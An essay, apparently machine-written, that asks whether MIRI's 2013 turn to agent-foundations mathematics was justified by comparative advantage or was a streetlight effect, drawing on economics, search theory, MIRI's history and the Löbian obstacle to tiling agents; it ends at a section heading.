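# Comparative Advantage or Streetlight Effect? How Agent Foundations Was Chosen as an Alignment Research Agenda

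## What comparative advantage and the streetlight effect mean for choosing research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in January 2013. From that year it put most of its effort into what later became known as agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason, decide, model the world and trust its successors. One typical problem is what probability a reasoner should give to a mathematical statement that it has not had time to prove. Another is how a program could have good grounds for trusting a more capable program that it wrote. MIRI's researchers did this work because they wanted to solve the alignment problem, which is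 how to make a powerful AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, and they expected to need a better theory of such systems first.

MIRI did little work on machine learning in those years. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, has since become the method behind the leading AI systems, and people still argue about whether MIRI chose well. Its leaders said that hardly anyone else was working on agent foundations, that the work suited their skills, and that the results would help whatever kind of AI people built. Critics said that a group of mathematically minded people had studied what they knew how to study and come up with the justification afterwards.

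When the leaders point to skills, they appeal to comparative advantage, an idea from economics. The critics allege the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where it is easy rather than where the answer is likely to be. Stated precisely, both ideas give less support to either side than they do as slogans.

### Comparative advantage

A person has an absolute advantage in a task if they do it better than others. They have a comparative advantage if they give up less other work to do it than others would. The economist David Ricardo worked out the difference in 1817. In his example, Portugal needs the labour of 90 men for a year to make cloth that would take 100 men in England. Portugal is better at making cloth, but it still gains by importing cloth from England, because its workers produce more value by making wine.

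Suppose a theorist and an engineer both want to make AI safe. The figures are invented, and each is how much one of them would produce in a year spent entirely on one kind of work.

| | Theory | Engineering | What one unit of theory costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorist | 4 | 2 | half a unit of engineering |
| Engineer | 5 | 10 | 2 units of engineering |

The engineer is better at both theory and engineering. But the theorist gives up only half a unit of engineering for each unit of theory, while the engineer gives up two, so the theorist has the comparative advantage in theory. If each splits the year evenly between the two, they produce a total of 4.5 units of theory and 6 of engineering. If the theorist does only theory and the engineer spends a tenth of the year on it, they still produce 4.5 units of theory, but 9 of engineering.

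But comparative advantage is a good guide only within limits. A year of the theorist's time yields either 4 units of theory or 2 of engineering, so theory is the better use of it only if a unit of theory is worth more than half a unit of engineering. If it is worth only 0.3, the year of theory is worth 1.2 and the year of engineering is worth 2, so the theorist should do engineering, even though they do it badly and the engineer is far better at it. If a unit of theory is worth more than 2 units of engineering, the engineer should switch to theory too. Each should do the work in which they have the comparative advantage only if the value is between 0.5 and 2. Boudreaux, in *Comparative Advantage*, finds the same kind of range for two islanders who trade bananas and fish: both benefit if the price of a fish is between half a banana and a whole one.

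The islanders can agree on a price by bargaining, but alignment research has no market that would reveal what a theorem is worth. Someone has to judge its worth, and the theorist's talents don't determine the answer. *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*, a post about hiring, describes job candidates who considered what they could supply but not what anyone needed. They were superb at tuning their employer's obscure database and concluded that they should stay there.

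Whether to specialise by comparative advantage also depends on what other people do. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* gives a case in which Carlie would have 2 units of impact in research and 7 in outreach, and Dave would have 1 and 4. If outreach can use them both, both should do it, for a total of 11, and they don't need to coordinate. If each role has room for only one person, Dave should do the research, since 7 + 1 is more than 2 + 4, even though Carlie is better at research and Dave would have more impact in outreach. But if Dave will take the outreach role regardless, Carlie should do the research. So the argument applies only when roles fill up or depend on each other, and when colleagues adjust to one another's choices.

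A claim of comparative advantage also needs a comparison group, and for MIRI the choice of group matters a good deal. MIRI drew support from effective altruists, the movement of people trying to do the most good with limited resources, and 80,000 Hours had the impression that mathematics and philosophy were fairly common skills among them. A skill is a weaker basis for comparative advantage in a group where many people have it. A logician may have a clear comparative advantage in theoretical work compared with machine learning engineers, but none compared with the members of a university logic department. An institute can also change its skills more easily than a person can, because it can hire. Its staff's skills partly result from its earlier choices, so it cannot treat them entirely as a given when it defends those choices.

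Dai (2018), in *Counterintuitive Comparative Advantage*, makes a point more favourable to MIRI. He describes himself as a good programmer and a terrible philosopher, but he noticed that nearly everyone else was even worse at philosophy and that some philosophical questions might matter a great deal. He adds that being among the first to see a problem gives an even bigger comparative advantage than talent does, because other people can't make progress on a problem they have never heard of. MIRI was early to the alignment problem. But anyone who arrives early has this advantage, whatever their training, so it is a reason to work on alignment in general rather than on its mathematical side in particular.

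### The streetlight effect

The streetlight effect is named after a joke. A policeman finds a drunk searching for his keys under a streetlight and asks whether he lost them there. The drunk says he lost them in the park, but the light is better here. The earliest printed version known to O'Toole (*Joke*, 2013) appeared in the *Boston Herald* on 24 May 1924, and has a man drop a two-dollar bill on Atlantic Avenue and look for it in Copley Square. In 1964 the philosopher Abraham Kaplan applied the story to social science methodology, calling it "the drunkard's search". He paired it with a failing he called the law of the instrument, in which a small boy with a hammer finds that everything needs pounding. Critics who accuse MIRI of the streetlight effect have usually meant something of both failings.

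The drunk is foolish to search under the streetlight because he knows he lost his keys elsewhere. Researchers don't know where the answer is, but they can work out mathematically where to search. Let p be the chance that the answer lies in a given place, and q the chance that one search of that place finds it if it is there. The next search of that place succeeds with probability p × q. If all searches require the same resources and all answers are equally valuable, the best plan is to search wherever p × q is highest and revise the values of p after every failure.

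Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, gives the general rule for searches that take different amounts of time, which is to choose the place with the highest p × q ÷ t, where t is the time one search takes. David Blackwell and, independently, Black (in 1965) found this solution. The rule can be explained by swapping two neighbouring searches. If search A has chance a of success and takes time s, and search B has chance b and takes time t, then doing A first delays B's possible success by s, an expected loss of b × s, while doing B first loses a × t. So A should come first when a ÷ s is greater than b ÷ t, and any plan that breaks this order can be improved by a swap.

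Suppose there is a 10% chance that the answer is in the light, where a search would find it half the time (p = 0.1, q = 0.5), and a 90% chance that it is in the dark, where a search would find it one time in fifty (p = 0.9, q = 0.02). After a failed search in the light, Bayes' rule multiplies the light's p by 1 − q, which is 0.5, and then rescales both chances to add up to 1.

| Failed searches in the light | p in the light | p in the dark | p × q in the light | p × q in the dark |
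|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.0500 | 0.0180 |
| 1 | 0.053 | 0.947 | 0.0263 | 0.0189 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.973 | 0.0135 | 0.0195 |

At the start, a search in the light is nearly three times as likely to find the keys as a search in the dark, even though the keys are probably not in the light. After two failures, the dark is the better place to look, and the searcher should make nineteen attempts there before trying the light again. If each search in the dark took three times as long, the first switch would come after four failures instead of two. Searching in the light can therefore be right, but staying there too long is a mistake, because someone who never leaves has a 90% chance of never finding the keys.

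Search teams use this reasoning. When Air France Flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic in June 2009, investigators knew only that the wreck lay within 40 nautical miles of the last reported position. Searches in 2009 and 2010 failed. Stone, Keller and colleagues then built a probability map from 75,000 possible positions, lowering the weight of each one according to how likely the failed searches would have been to detect a wreck there (*Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, 2014). Searchers followed the map in 2011 and found the wreck in a week. Much of the input was still judgement. The team weighted their three starting scenarios 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3 after discussions with the investigators, and Stone and colleagues note that searchers often have to estimate subjectively how well their sensors detect the object.

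The rule is much harder to apply to research. A sonar sweep that finds nothing has plainly failed, but a year of mathematics nearly always produces something, and researchers can read a partial result as a sign that they are getting closer to the answer. If they never count a search as failed, p never falls and they never have a reason under the rule to leave. Nobody can measure p or q for a research programme either. Still, the rule helps separate the effect of skill from the streetlight charge. A mathematician's training raises q for mathematical problems, but the charge is about p, the chance that the answer to alignment is mathematical in the first place, which training doesn't affect.

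4gravitons' *In Defense of the Streetlight* (2019), a post on a physics blog, defends the lamp on other grounds. It concedes that scientists sometimes fool themselves into solving an easy problem instead of a hard one, but points out that, unlike drunks, they can build night-vision goggles in the light and take them into the park. In the terms above, work in the light may raise q in the dark. Suppose a year of toolmaking has no chance of finding the answer directly but lifts q in the dark from 0.02 to 0.06. Over two years the toolmaker has a 5.4% chance of success, compared with about 3.6% for someone who spends both years searching in the dark. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, also defended starting in the light. This kind of defence holds for agent foundations only if the theorems help with the AI systems that people actually build.

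In *Look Under the Light Post*, Worley applies the joke to alignment but changes it so that the man has no idea where he dropped his keys. Each person's interests and abilities are their lamp, so if many people search under their own lamps and call out what they find, together they cover a lot of street. Worley adds that people should pick problems they believe to be relevant, preferably neglected ones, and not any problem they can "rationalize" as possibly relevant. The argument assumes a crowd with varied skills, so it is weaker for a single institute whose members mostly share one kind of training. It also conflicts with the joke's usual moral, which *The drunk and the lamppost* gives as advice to researchers not to choose an area *just* because the light is better there, unless "just" means that better light can be one reason but not the only one.

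### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists usually compare problems by three factors. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the problem, or a given share of it. Tractability is how much progress a given amount of extra work would bring. Neglectedness is how little work the problem already gets. With extra work measured as a percentage of existing work, the three multiply to give the good that one more person would do:

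good per extra person = (good per share solved) × (share solved per 1% more work) × (percentage of work that one person adds)

Neglectedness counts for so much because of the last term. One more researcher adds 10% to a field of ten people and 0.1% to a field of a thousand. If the two fields are equally important and tractable, the newcomer does a hundred times as much good in the small one. This was a strong argument for agent foundations, which had very few researchers. But the factors multiply, so a problem that is a hundred times less important loses the whole advantage, and a problem with no bearing on AI safety is worth nothing however few people work on it. A field can also have few researchers because competent people looked into it and left.

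Skill enters separately, usually as a fourth factor called personal fit, which 80,000 Hours defines as a person's long-run productivity in a job relative to others likely to take it. It is hard to keep separate in practice. Mathematicians who ask which problems are tractable will tend to ask which problems they can see how to start on, and so count their own training twice, once as personal fit and once as tractability. This seems the most likely way for careful people to fall into the streetlight effect while using a framework meant to prevent it.

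### The cause of a choice and its justification

Why MIRI chose agent foundations is a separate question from whether the choice was good. A cause is whatever led people to choose, while a justification is a reason that makes the choice a good one, whether or not it influenced anyone at the time. A researcher may choose the most useful problem in the field purely out of love for logic, or a poor one after weighing every factor carefully.

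The cause of the choice and its justification also call for different evidence. To explain the cause, it helps to know who was on the staff and when, what the leaders wrote before and after the decision, and whether they would have dropped the mathematics if their own reasons had favored other work. The justification depends on whether the problems bore on real AI systems, how much progress the researchers made, and what else they could have done with the time. A theorem's usefulness does not depend on whether MIRI's founders simply liked mathematics or on whether their decision in 2013 was sincere and well argued.

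Critics who accuse MIRI of rationalisation mean that it gave reasons for a choice it had made on other grounds. The timing is suspicious if the skills came first, then the choice, then the reasons. Having the skills before the reasons is not in itself evidence of rationalisation, because an honest argument from comparative advantage has to start from the skills people already have. Even reasons given after the choice may be true. Rationalisation matters most to outsiders who cannot judge the mathematics themselves and have to rely on MIRI's word that it is relevant. If MIRI would have called it relevant whether or not it was, its word is very little evidence about p.

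## 2000 to early 2013: how the institute chose mathematics

For most of its first twelve years the institute did little mathematics. From 2000 to 2004 it consisted only of Yudkowsky, who was self-taught and had attended neither high school nor college. It then grew, but by 2006 most of its effort went into outreach, and according to MIRI's *2013 in Review* this changed only in early 2013.

### From programming a mind to proving theorems

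At nineteen, before he had an institute, Yudkowsky already had firm opinions about how to build an AI. In *Classical AI vs. connectionism*, an email to a discussion list, Yudkowsky (1998) rejected both main approaches of the day. Classical AI treats thinking as the manipulation of symbols according to rules. Connectionists held that nobody can program intelligence explicitly and that it has to emerge in a neural network. He called both "flat wrong" and wrote that programmers would have to work hard to write thought by hand. His model was Copycat, Douglas Hofstadter's program for finding analogies, which breaks an analogy down into simple parts. He had no special attachment to logic at this point.

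The institute's first aim, in 2000, was to create smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because Yudkowsky assumed that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. He soon became less sure of this, and his long 2001 essay *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* described the design features and cognitive architecture that he thought would make an AI benevolent. By about 2003 he regarded safety as the central problem. In 2011 he was still telling audiences that the institute's job was to work out how to build a Friendly AI and then build one.

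He abandoned several early projects, including a programming language called Flare, which he decided was the wrong problem. In 2002 he wrote about the evolutionary psychology of human intelligence, believing he was writing about AI. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he describes this as folly and writes that it ended when he understood the general idea of an optimisation process, meaning anything that steers events towards a narrow range of outcomes, whether or not it thinks like a human.

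The institute took up mathematics gradually during the same years. Between 2003 and 2009 Yudkowsky worked on the theory of an AI that chooses actions by their consequences, partly with Marcello Herreshoff and, in the summer of 2006, with Peter de Blanc and Nick Hay. He developed a decision theory around 2005. In 2009 he and Herreshoff worked on what MIRI calls the Löbian obstacle. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent and sufficiently powerful formal system cannot prove, in general, that whatever it proves is true. An AI that reasons within such a system therefore cannot prove that the proofs of a successor using the same system are reliable, so it has trouble justifying its trust in that successor.

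MIRI published little of this. It listed its published Friendly AI research for 2000 to 2012 as a few non-technical works, some philosophical writing on decision theory, and three somewhat technical papers by de Blanc and Daniel Dewey. It added that Yudkowsky alone had made far more unpublished progress in those years than its workshops made in 2013, but outsiders could not check that claim.

Yudkowsky's interest in mathematical theory began up to ten years before the 2013 strategy, so MIRI already had some inclination toward mathematics when it chose that strategy. But he came to mathematical theory after trying other things, and he was not trained as a mathematician.

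### Neural networks and opaque methods

By 2006 Yudkowsky had an argument against neural networks that he hadn't made in his 1998 email. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a draft book chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that neural networks are opaque because their users don't know how they reach decisions and cannot easily find out. He thought a Friendly AI would rewrite itself many times while preserving its goal exactly, and that the people who developed neural networks had not been thinking about that. His nightmare was that the field would develop mature, powerful techniques that could produce unfriendly AI, but that nobody could use them to build a friendly one without redoing three decades of work.

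Bill Hibbard questioned Yudkowsky's grasp of those techniques. The chapter cites a 2001 article by Hibbard as an example of technical failure. Hibbard answered in *Reply to AIRisk* that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework in which a system learns from rewards, with feed-forward neural networks, a specific kind of algorithm.

Two blog posts from late 2008 are more dismissive. In "Logical or Connectionist AI?", on 17 November, Yudkowsky complained that people outside the field had spent thirty years hailing neural networks as a revolutionary new idea, though he conceded that thirty years without real AI proved nothing in particular. According to a summary reposted by MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?*, his main point was that logical and connectionist systems are just two designs out of many. In "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence",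 on 7 December, he attacked the hope of building an intelligence without understanding it. When readers reread the old posts in 2012, one objected under *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that outperform other methods even though people don't understand them.

That reader was right. Someone who expected neural networks to succeed is unlikely to have written those posts. Yudkowsky's defenders fairly say that he was attacking the bad argument that networks must become intelligent because they resemble the brain. They are also right that neural networks looked unimpressive to almost everyone in 2008.

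The dates matter more than the failed forecast for understanding the choice of agenda. Yudkowsky dismissed neural networks in 1998, before he worried about safety, so the safety argument cannot have been his original reason. It may still have been his real reason by 2006, since he had given up many of his other early opinions by then. It also explains the appeal of mathematics fairly well, because someone who wants an AI to keep exactly the same goal through many rewrites will want something close to a proof.

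### Whether the next problems were mathematical

In September 2008, in *The Level Above Mine*, Yudkowsky wrote about people he thought were more able than he was, including the physicist E. T. Jaynes and the mathematician John Conway. The economist Robin Hanson commented that Yudkowsky's faith in mathematics was misplaced. Yudkowsky replied that he had "a specific sense that the specific next problems" he had to solve would require more mathematics than he had used so far. He did not mean very advanced mathematics, and he shared Hanson's dislike of mathematics done to look impressive.

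By his own account, then, the problems called for more of a skill in which he felt outclassed. This doesn't fit the idea that he chose problems to suit his talents, although he was talking about problems he had already chosen.

Wei Dai answered in 2011 that the main problems in Friendly AI seemed philosophical. He considered mathematical skill very useful but secondary, because researchers usually had no idea how to approach a problem and were not just one piece of mathematics away from understanding it. Dai guessed that philosophical intuition was the rarest ability needed, since nobody knows how to teach it or test for it in young people. He also quoted Herreshoff's opinion that Yudkowsky was "head and shoulders above Conway" in this respect. If Conway was the better mathematician and Yudkowsky the better philosopher, then by comparative advantage Yudkowsky should have worked on the philosophy.

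The two also disagreed about whether different people could do the conceptual and the formal work. Dai suspected Yudkowsky of planning to settle the concepts and leave the formalising to others. In cryptography, Dai wrote, the same people usually invent a concept of security, define it formally and prove theorems about it, because the available proof techniques limit which concepts are usable. He added that even with hundreds of people attacking one another's ideas, cryptographers still discover years later that a formal definition of security was wrong.

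### Karnofsky's criticism

When Holden Karnofsky (2011), who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed the institute's staff that February, they were working on many different projects. Yudkowsky was turning his online essays into two books on rationality. Michael Vassar wanted to assemble a panel of experts to interpret research on subjects such as nutrition. Others were running a programme for visiting fellows or trying to publish academic papers. The staff were also working on decision theory and "friendliness theory". Karnofsky told them that he had little sense of whether they had the right team, and that their publications were in philosophy, which he thought was of questionable relevance.

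He suggested that people with real insight into AI should be able to produce something useful and harmless along the way, such as software for speech recognition or translation. The staff answered that releasing knowledge generally useful for building AI could be dangerous. So two years before the institute turned to mathematics, its staff gave a reason for avoiding practical AI work that had nothing to do with skills.

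In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, posted on 11 May 2012, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. He saw no qualifications or achievements that specifically suited its staff to understanding the key issues in AI. He thought they were too inclined to hire people who shared their preconceptions, and that they had passed up chances to test themselves, for example by aiming for accomplishments that would impress outsiders. Some of their work reminded him of trying to design Facebook before anyone used the internet. He also thought there was over a 90% chance that their concept of Friendly goals would end up seeming meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

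Karnofsky therefore doubted both p (the relevance of the theory) and q (the ability of the staff). His separate point about feedback may be more serious, because people searching without feedback don't notice when their search has failed.

Karnofsky complained that the institute did too little theory for its stated goals and spent most of its time on other things, such as blog posts, rationality training and popular books. He did not accuse it of being a group of mathematicians indulging themselves. Muehlhauser agreed with much of the criticism, especially of the institute's past competence, and wrote in the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that it was making comprehensive changes. By April 2013 a separate organisation had taken over the rationality training, Singularity University had acquired the annual conference, and MIRI was doing only research. These changes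 dealt with the lack of focus but gave Karnofsky no new reason to think the theory was relevant.

### The reasons MIRI gave in April 2013

MIRI (2013) explained its turn to mathematics in a strategy post that April, after dozens of hours of planning and advice from more than twenty outsiders. In November 2012, four researchers had met for a week-long workshop and produced a new probabilistic logic. Alfred Tarski had proved in the 1930s that a sufficiently expressive formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. The new logic partly avoids this limit by letting a language describe the probabilities of its own sentences, with an error as small as one likes. MIRI found the workshop "surprisingly productive", and it gave MIRI the idea of holding more.

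MIRI weighed mathematics against several other uses of its money. It saw less value in further expository writing, since Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence and a survey article were on their way. It also considered strategy research, which studies how AI is likely to develop and what people could do about it. MIRI believed good strategy research had high value, and assigned Carl Shulman to it for nearly all of 2013, but thought more money would not produce much more of it. Very few people had the necessary knowledge and analytic ability, and newcomers could not easily catch up because most of the existing analysis had not been written down clearly.

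This is a sound reason to spend the next dollar elsewhere, but a weaker reason to move MIRI's own researchers off strategy research. If very few people can do that research, and two of them (Shulman and Yudkowsky) work at MIRI, their scarcity counts in favour of keeping them on it.

MIRI then claimed "a comparative advantage in Friendly AI research". Its evidence was that Yudkowsky "has done more than anyone" to develop the technical side of the theory, and that MIRI had become a hub for the work by hosting workshops. Having done more than anyone suggests only an absolute advantage, because MIRI's comparative advantage would have been in strategy research if its lead there was even bigger.

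The decision to cut back on outreach rests on a better argument, although MIRI didn't describe it as comparative advantage. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge had begun to do more outreach about AI, and they had prestige that MIRI could not match. If Oxford is better at outreach and MIRI is better at the mathematics, then MIRI has a comparative advantage in the mathematics, whatever the exact figures. Later events supported this division of labour. Muehlhauser reported in MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) that the university groups had had substantial success with outreach, and that AI researchers were beginning to ask what the technical research agenda was.

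This shows only that MIRI should prefer mathematics to outreach. MIRI did not discuss experiments on machine learning systems as an option in the post, although a deep neural network had won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin the previous autumn. The institute had told Karnofsky in 2011 why it avoided practical AI work, but in 2013 it did not repeat that reason or compare its skills with those such experiments would need.

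MIRI also expected mathematics to win academic attention more easily than strategy research, which crosses disciplines, involves speculation and depends on assumptions that other academics may not share. Any mathematician with the right background can quickly understand a well-stated problem and may want to work on it without thinking it socially important. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, read and commented on a draft of a new MIRI result within hours of MIRI posting it.

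Gowers's interest was good evidence that the problem was well posed, but not that it mattered for AI safety, since on MIRI's own account mathematicians could take an interest without having a view on that. MIRI's experience that year weakened the argument further. MIRI reported that people who treated the problems as ordinary mathematics could work all day on something very close to what it cared about and produce nothing of value for Friendly AI. Most of the new progress came from people thinking about Friendly AI itself. The leading researchers MIRI hoped to attract often complained that its work was not formal or clear enough to follow without more effort than they wanted to spend.

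The reasons about hiring and attention concern how easily MIRI could get mathematics done and noticed. They raise q but don't change p. The case for relevance had to come from MIRI's wider belief that a Friendly AI was a promising way to reduce the danger and that its theory would turn out to be mathematical. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (October 2013), critics asked Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser in person what they were working on and why.

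### Why philosophy came second

MIRI passed over philosophy for the same two reasons: good work was hard to buy and attracted little academic attention. Yet it believed that many of the problems were still philosophical. For instance, nobody could yet state precisely how to extrapolate human values. *So You Want to Save the World*, Muehlhauser's earlier list of open problems, had described all of them as far from mathematically precise. So in 2013 MIRI could offer mathematicians only the few problems that someone had already made precise. It hoped that the rest would become precise in time.

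Muehlhauser gave his reasons for this hope later in 2013, in MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*. Philosophers had argued for centuries about how we learn what causes what. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that we can sometimes infer causes from data without an experiment, and engineers then wrote software that does it in seconds. Muehlhauser expected the problems of Friendly AI to follow the same route. But he admitted people are much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics, without leaving anything out, than at turning mathematics into engineering. His example was Solomonoff induction, a formal method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and favours the simpler ones. Some very sophisticated thinkers had called it a perfect theory of induction, but it fell short for subtle reasons. He thought a mistake like this could be fatal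 when someone built the first self-improving AI.

On this account, people are worst at the step from philosophy to mathematics, and a mistake there could do the most harm. That is a strong reason to work on this step, even if such work is hard to get by funding it. MIRI could partly answer this concern, because some of its mathematical research did take this step. Hofstadter's idea of superrationality holds that agents who know they reason alike will cooperate, and MIRI believed that its workshop participants had mostly succeeded in turning this idea into mathematics. It offered toy versions of other problems as a way to gain insight, and did not claim to have solved the philosophical problems behind them.

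The example of causation may also mislead. A participant in *Outside Views and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, a 2013 discussion, observed that the philosophical problems people went on to solve were generally those whose answers could easily be checked by proof or experiment, and doubted that the problems of Friendly AI were like that. If the participant was right, the history of philosophy turning into science reflects the streetlight effect and is a poor guide to the problems that remain.

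### Recruiting mathematicians

In 2013 MIRI preferred workshops to hiring, because a small workshop cost only about $5,000 and was a cheap way to find out how to produce results. It held five that year, and received 227 serious applications to attend between June and December. By the end of the year it had judged 60 of the applicants promising, with 47 applications still to process. Of those 60, 23 had come to a workshop, and about half of the 23 had had little or no earlier contact with MIRI. This was a good supply of people for an institute that could find hardly anyone to do strategy research.

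Altogether, 35 researchers took part in the workshops. Fifteen had doctorates, nine of them in mathematics and four in computer science. Only three were assistant professors or above, and nearly all were under 30. The workshops led to less independent work than MIRI had hoped, and by June 2014 it had concluded that newcomers found it difficult to contribute and that research workshops should be mostly for veterans. MIRI still called its agenda "highly tractable" because it thought more researchers could make much more progress, though progress on the problems MIRI had set itself is not necessarily progress towards safe AI.

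At the end of 2013 MIRI had five full-time staff, of whom only Yudkowsky was a researcher. It expected to hire two workshop participants in the first half of 2014. Most of its mathematicians therefore arrived after it had chosen mathematics, through workshops that selected for mathematical ability. This fits poorly with the simplest version of the critics' account, in which a group of mathematicians looked for a way to use their training.

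The choice of mathematics could also shape the staff's skills, as it did for Nate Soares, one of the two recruits. Soares was a software engineer who did not know enough mathematics to attend a workshop at the start of 2013. In March MIRI published a list of recommended courses for people who wanted to do its kind of research. Soares studied several of the textbooks on the list and attended a workshop before the end of the year. He joined the staff in 2014 and became executive director in 2015.

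## 2013: picking problems because people could work on them

One of the main problems MIRI gave its workshop mathematicians in 2013 was the Löbian obstacle, the difficulty an AI has in trusting a successor that relies on the same kind of proof. Yudkowsky thought the obstacle probably wouldn't matter for building an AI. MIRI worked on it because it was precise enough for other people to work on, as MIRI's leaders openly said.

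### Muehlhauser's case for starting in the light

Muehlhauser defended this way of choosing problems in a short essay on 24 June 2013, which began with an example of the harm the streetlight effect can do. In the early 1980s cardiologists knew that heart-attack patients with steady heartbeats were the most likely to survive, so they gave patients drugs that steadied the heartbeat, and the drugs became standard treatment. About ten years later doctors realised that the drugs were killing some 56,000 people a year. Researchers had measured heartbeats, which they could do immediately, and neglected the slower work of studying deaths.

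Muehlhauser found this easy to understand, since studies that last decades are expensive. But he thought the joke overlooked that a scientist who answers an easy question may find clues to a harder one, whereas the drunk learns almost nothing about the park by searching under the lamp. He therefore thought researchers should start with the easier questions and work towards the harder ones.

For questions too vague to study directly, he recommended a method the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls "bait and switch". The researcher replaces an unanswerable question with a precise one that captures part of it, answers the precise one, and then checks how much of the original question is left. MIRI's original question was how to ensure that an AI still serves its purpose after rewriting itself many times. The replacement was how an agent can approve successors that reason exactly as it does,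 despite Löb's theorem.

The heart drugs are an awkward example for this method, because doctors discovered their mistake by counting deaths and MIRI had nothing similar to count. Muehlhauser's other example, GiveWell, has the same weakness. Karnofsky says that in its early years GiveWell looked for charities with empirical evidence that they worked, which led it to global health. Even there, the evidence could be badly wrong. In 2011 GiveWell found five errors in the spreadsheet behind a well-known estimate for deworming pills, and correcting them made the treatment look about a hundred times more expensive. GiveWell could find these errors by checking the spreadsheet, but MIRI had no comparable way to find out whether it had replaced its question with the wrong one.

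In a footnote, Muehlhauser quoted a stronger view from Karnofsky, who had written in 2011 that "Researching topics we're bad at researching doesn't seem like a good idea", however important the topics are. Karnofsky thought that research on easier topics often has unexpected benefits. The technology behind the internet, for example, may have done more for political engagement in the United States than any study of political engagement. One commenter remembered Karnofsky telling the streetlight joke with keys scattered in both the light and the dark, so the searcher never needs to leave the lamp. That version suits a charity evaluator, which can be content with any very good charity, but not MIRI, which wanted to solve one particular problem. Muehlhauser did not rely on Karnofsky's argument and said he was only advising people who had already decided to tackle a hard question.

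Wei Dai objected in the comments that people can get absorbed in precise puzzles. His example was the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake a sleeper once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between, and ask her for the probability of heads. Philosophers have published dozens of papers on it, and Dai thought that all but the first few had contributed little. He had made progress by collecting many vague questions and looking for one idea that would answer them all. This led him to updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy in advance for every situation it might face. Another commenter replied that Dai had got his list of questions from puzzles like Sleeping Beauty. Dai agreed, but said people should have stepped back from the puzzles sooner.

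A third commenter asked what would keep a researcher working on the original question. Suppose she sets out to solve a famous problem in computer science and finds she needs some information theory first. She likes it, solves more problems there, earns more reputation, and never goes back. The commenter wondered whether this was the same as the problem MIRI was studying, of how an agent can keep its goal while it changes.

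Muehlhauser's essay gives no rule for when to stop choosing problems because they are tractable. MIRI's workshops suggested a partial answer, since most of the progress came from people who kept Friendly AI in mind. Keeping that goal in mind may stop a mathematician from drifting to irrelevant problems, but it relies on the mathematician's own idea of what an AI will be like.

### The Löbian obstacle

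In June 2013, Yudkowsky published a draft paper on the obstacle, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. He and Marcello Herreshoff had done the original research, and participants in MIRI's November 2012 and April 2013 workshops had refined it. According to LessWrong's *Tiling agents*, an agent tiles itself if it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which then do the same.

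Suppose an agent uses a proof system T, which includes ordinary arithmetic, and takes an action only if T proves that the action will achieve the agent's goal. The agent is considering whether to build a successor.

1. The successor will follow the same rule and use the same system T. It will be more capable, so the parent cannot work out in advance which actions it will take. The parent knows only that T will have proved that each of them achieves the goal.
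2. To approve the successor, the parent has to get from "T proves that this action achieves the goal" to "this action achieves the goal", whatever the action turns out to be. So it needs T to prove, for every statement φ of this kind, "if T proves φ, then φ is true".
3. Löb's theorem rules this out. If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T also proves φ itself. T can therefore vouch for its own proofs only of statements that it already proves.
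4. So the parent could trust the successor in this way only if T already proved that every action open to the successor would achieve the goal. In that case the parent would hardly need a cleverer successor.

Löb's theorem follows quickly from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which implies that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true". Add to T the assumption that φ is false, and call the result T\*. Then T\* proves that T does not prove φ. But T\* is consistent exactly when T does not prove φ, so T\* has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, T\* must be inconsistent, so T proves φ.

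An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system than its own. Call the weakest system T₀, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true. An agent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T₀, an agent that uses T₂ can approve one that uses T₁, and so on. But each generation must then use a weaker system than its parent, even though the AI is supposed to become more capable with every rewrite. An agent that starts with T₁₀₀ can have a hundred generations of descendants, and the last of them cannot approve a successor.

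Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described technical ways for an agent to avoid this loss of strength, but thought they had only partly solved the underlying puzzle. They extended the method to environments that follow fixed rules but are partly unknown, and very crudely to environments that involve chance. They also described two problems they could not solve even in part. First, the method does not carry over to an agent that reasons with probabilities, because new evidence can always lower a probability, whereas in logic a new fact never overturns an old proof. Second, an agent with limited computing power cannot find the best action, but accepting any action that is good enough is too weak a rule.

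Yudkowsky considered these later problems more important than the Löbian obstacle, but he said that readers would not have understood them without the four chapters of mathematics that came first. This is the best evidence for Muehlhauser's method in 2013, because work on the easy question did produce harder and more relevant ones. Answering them took much longer. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not affect agents who reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would tile. *Understanding Trust* sketches basic results of that kind, twelve years later.

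### Why proof, and why this model of an AI

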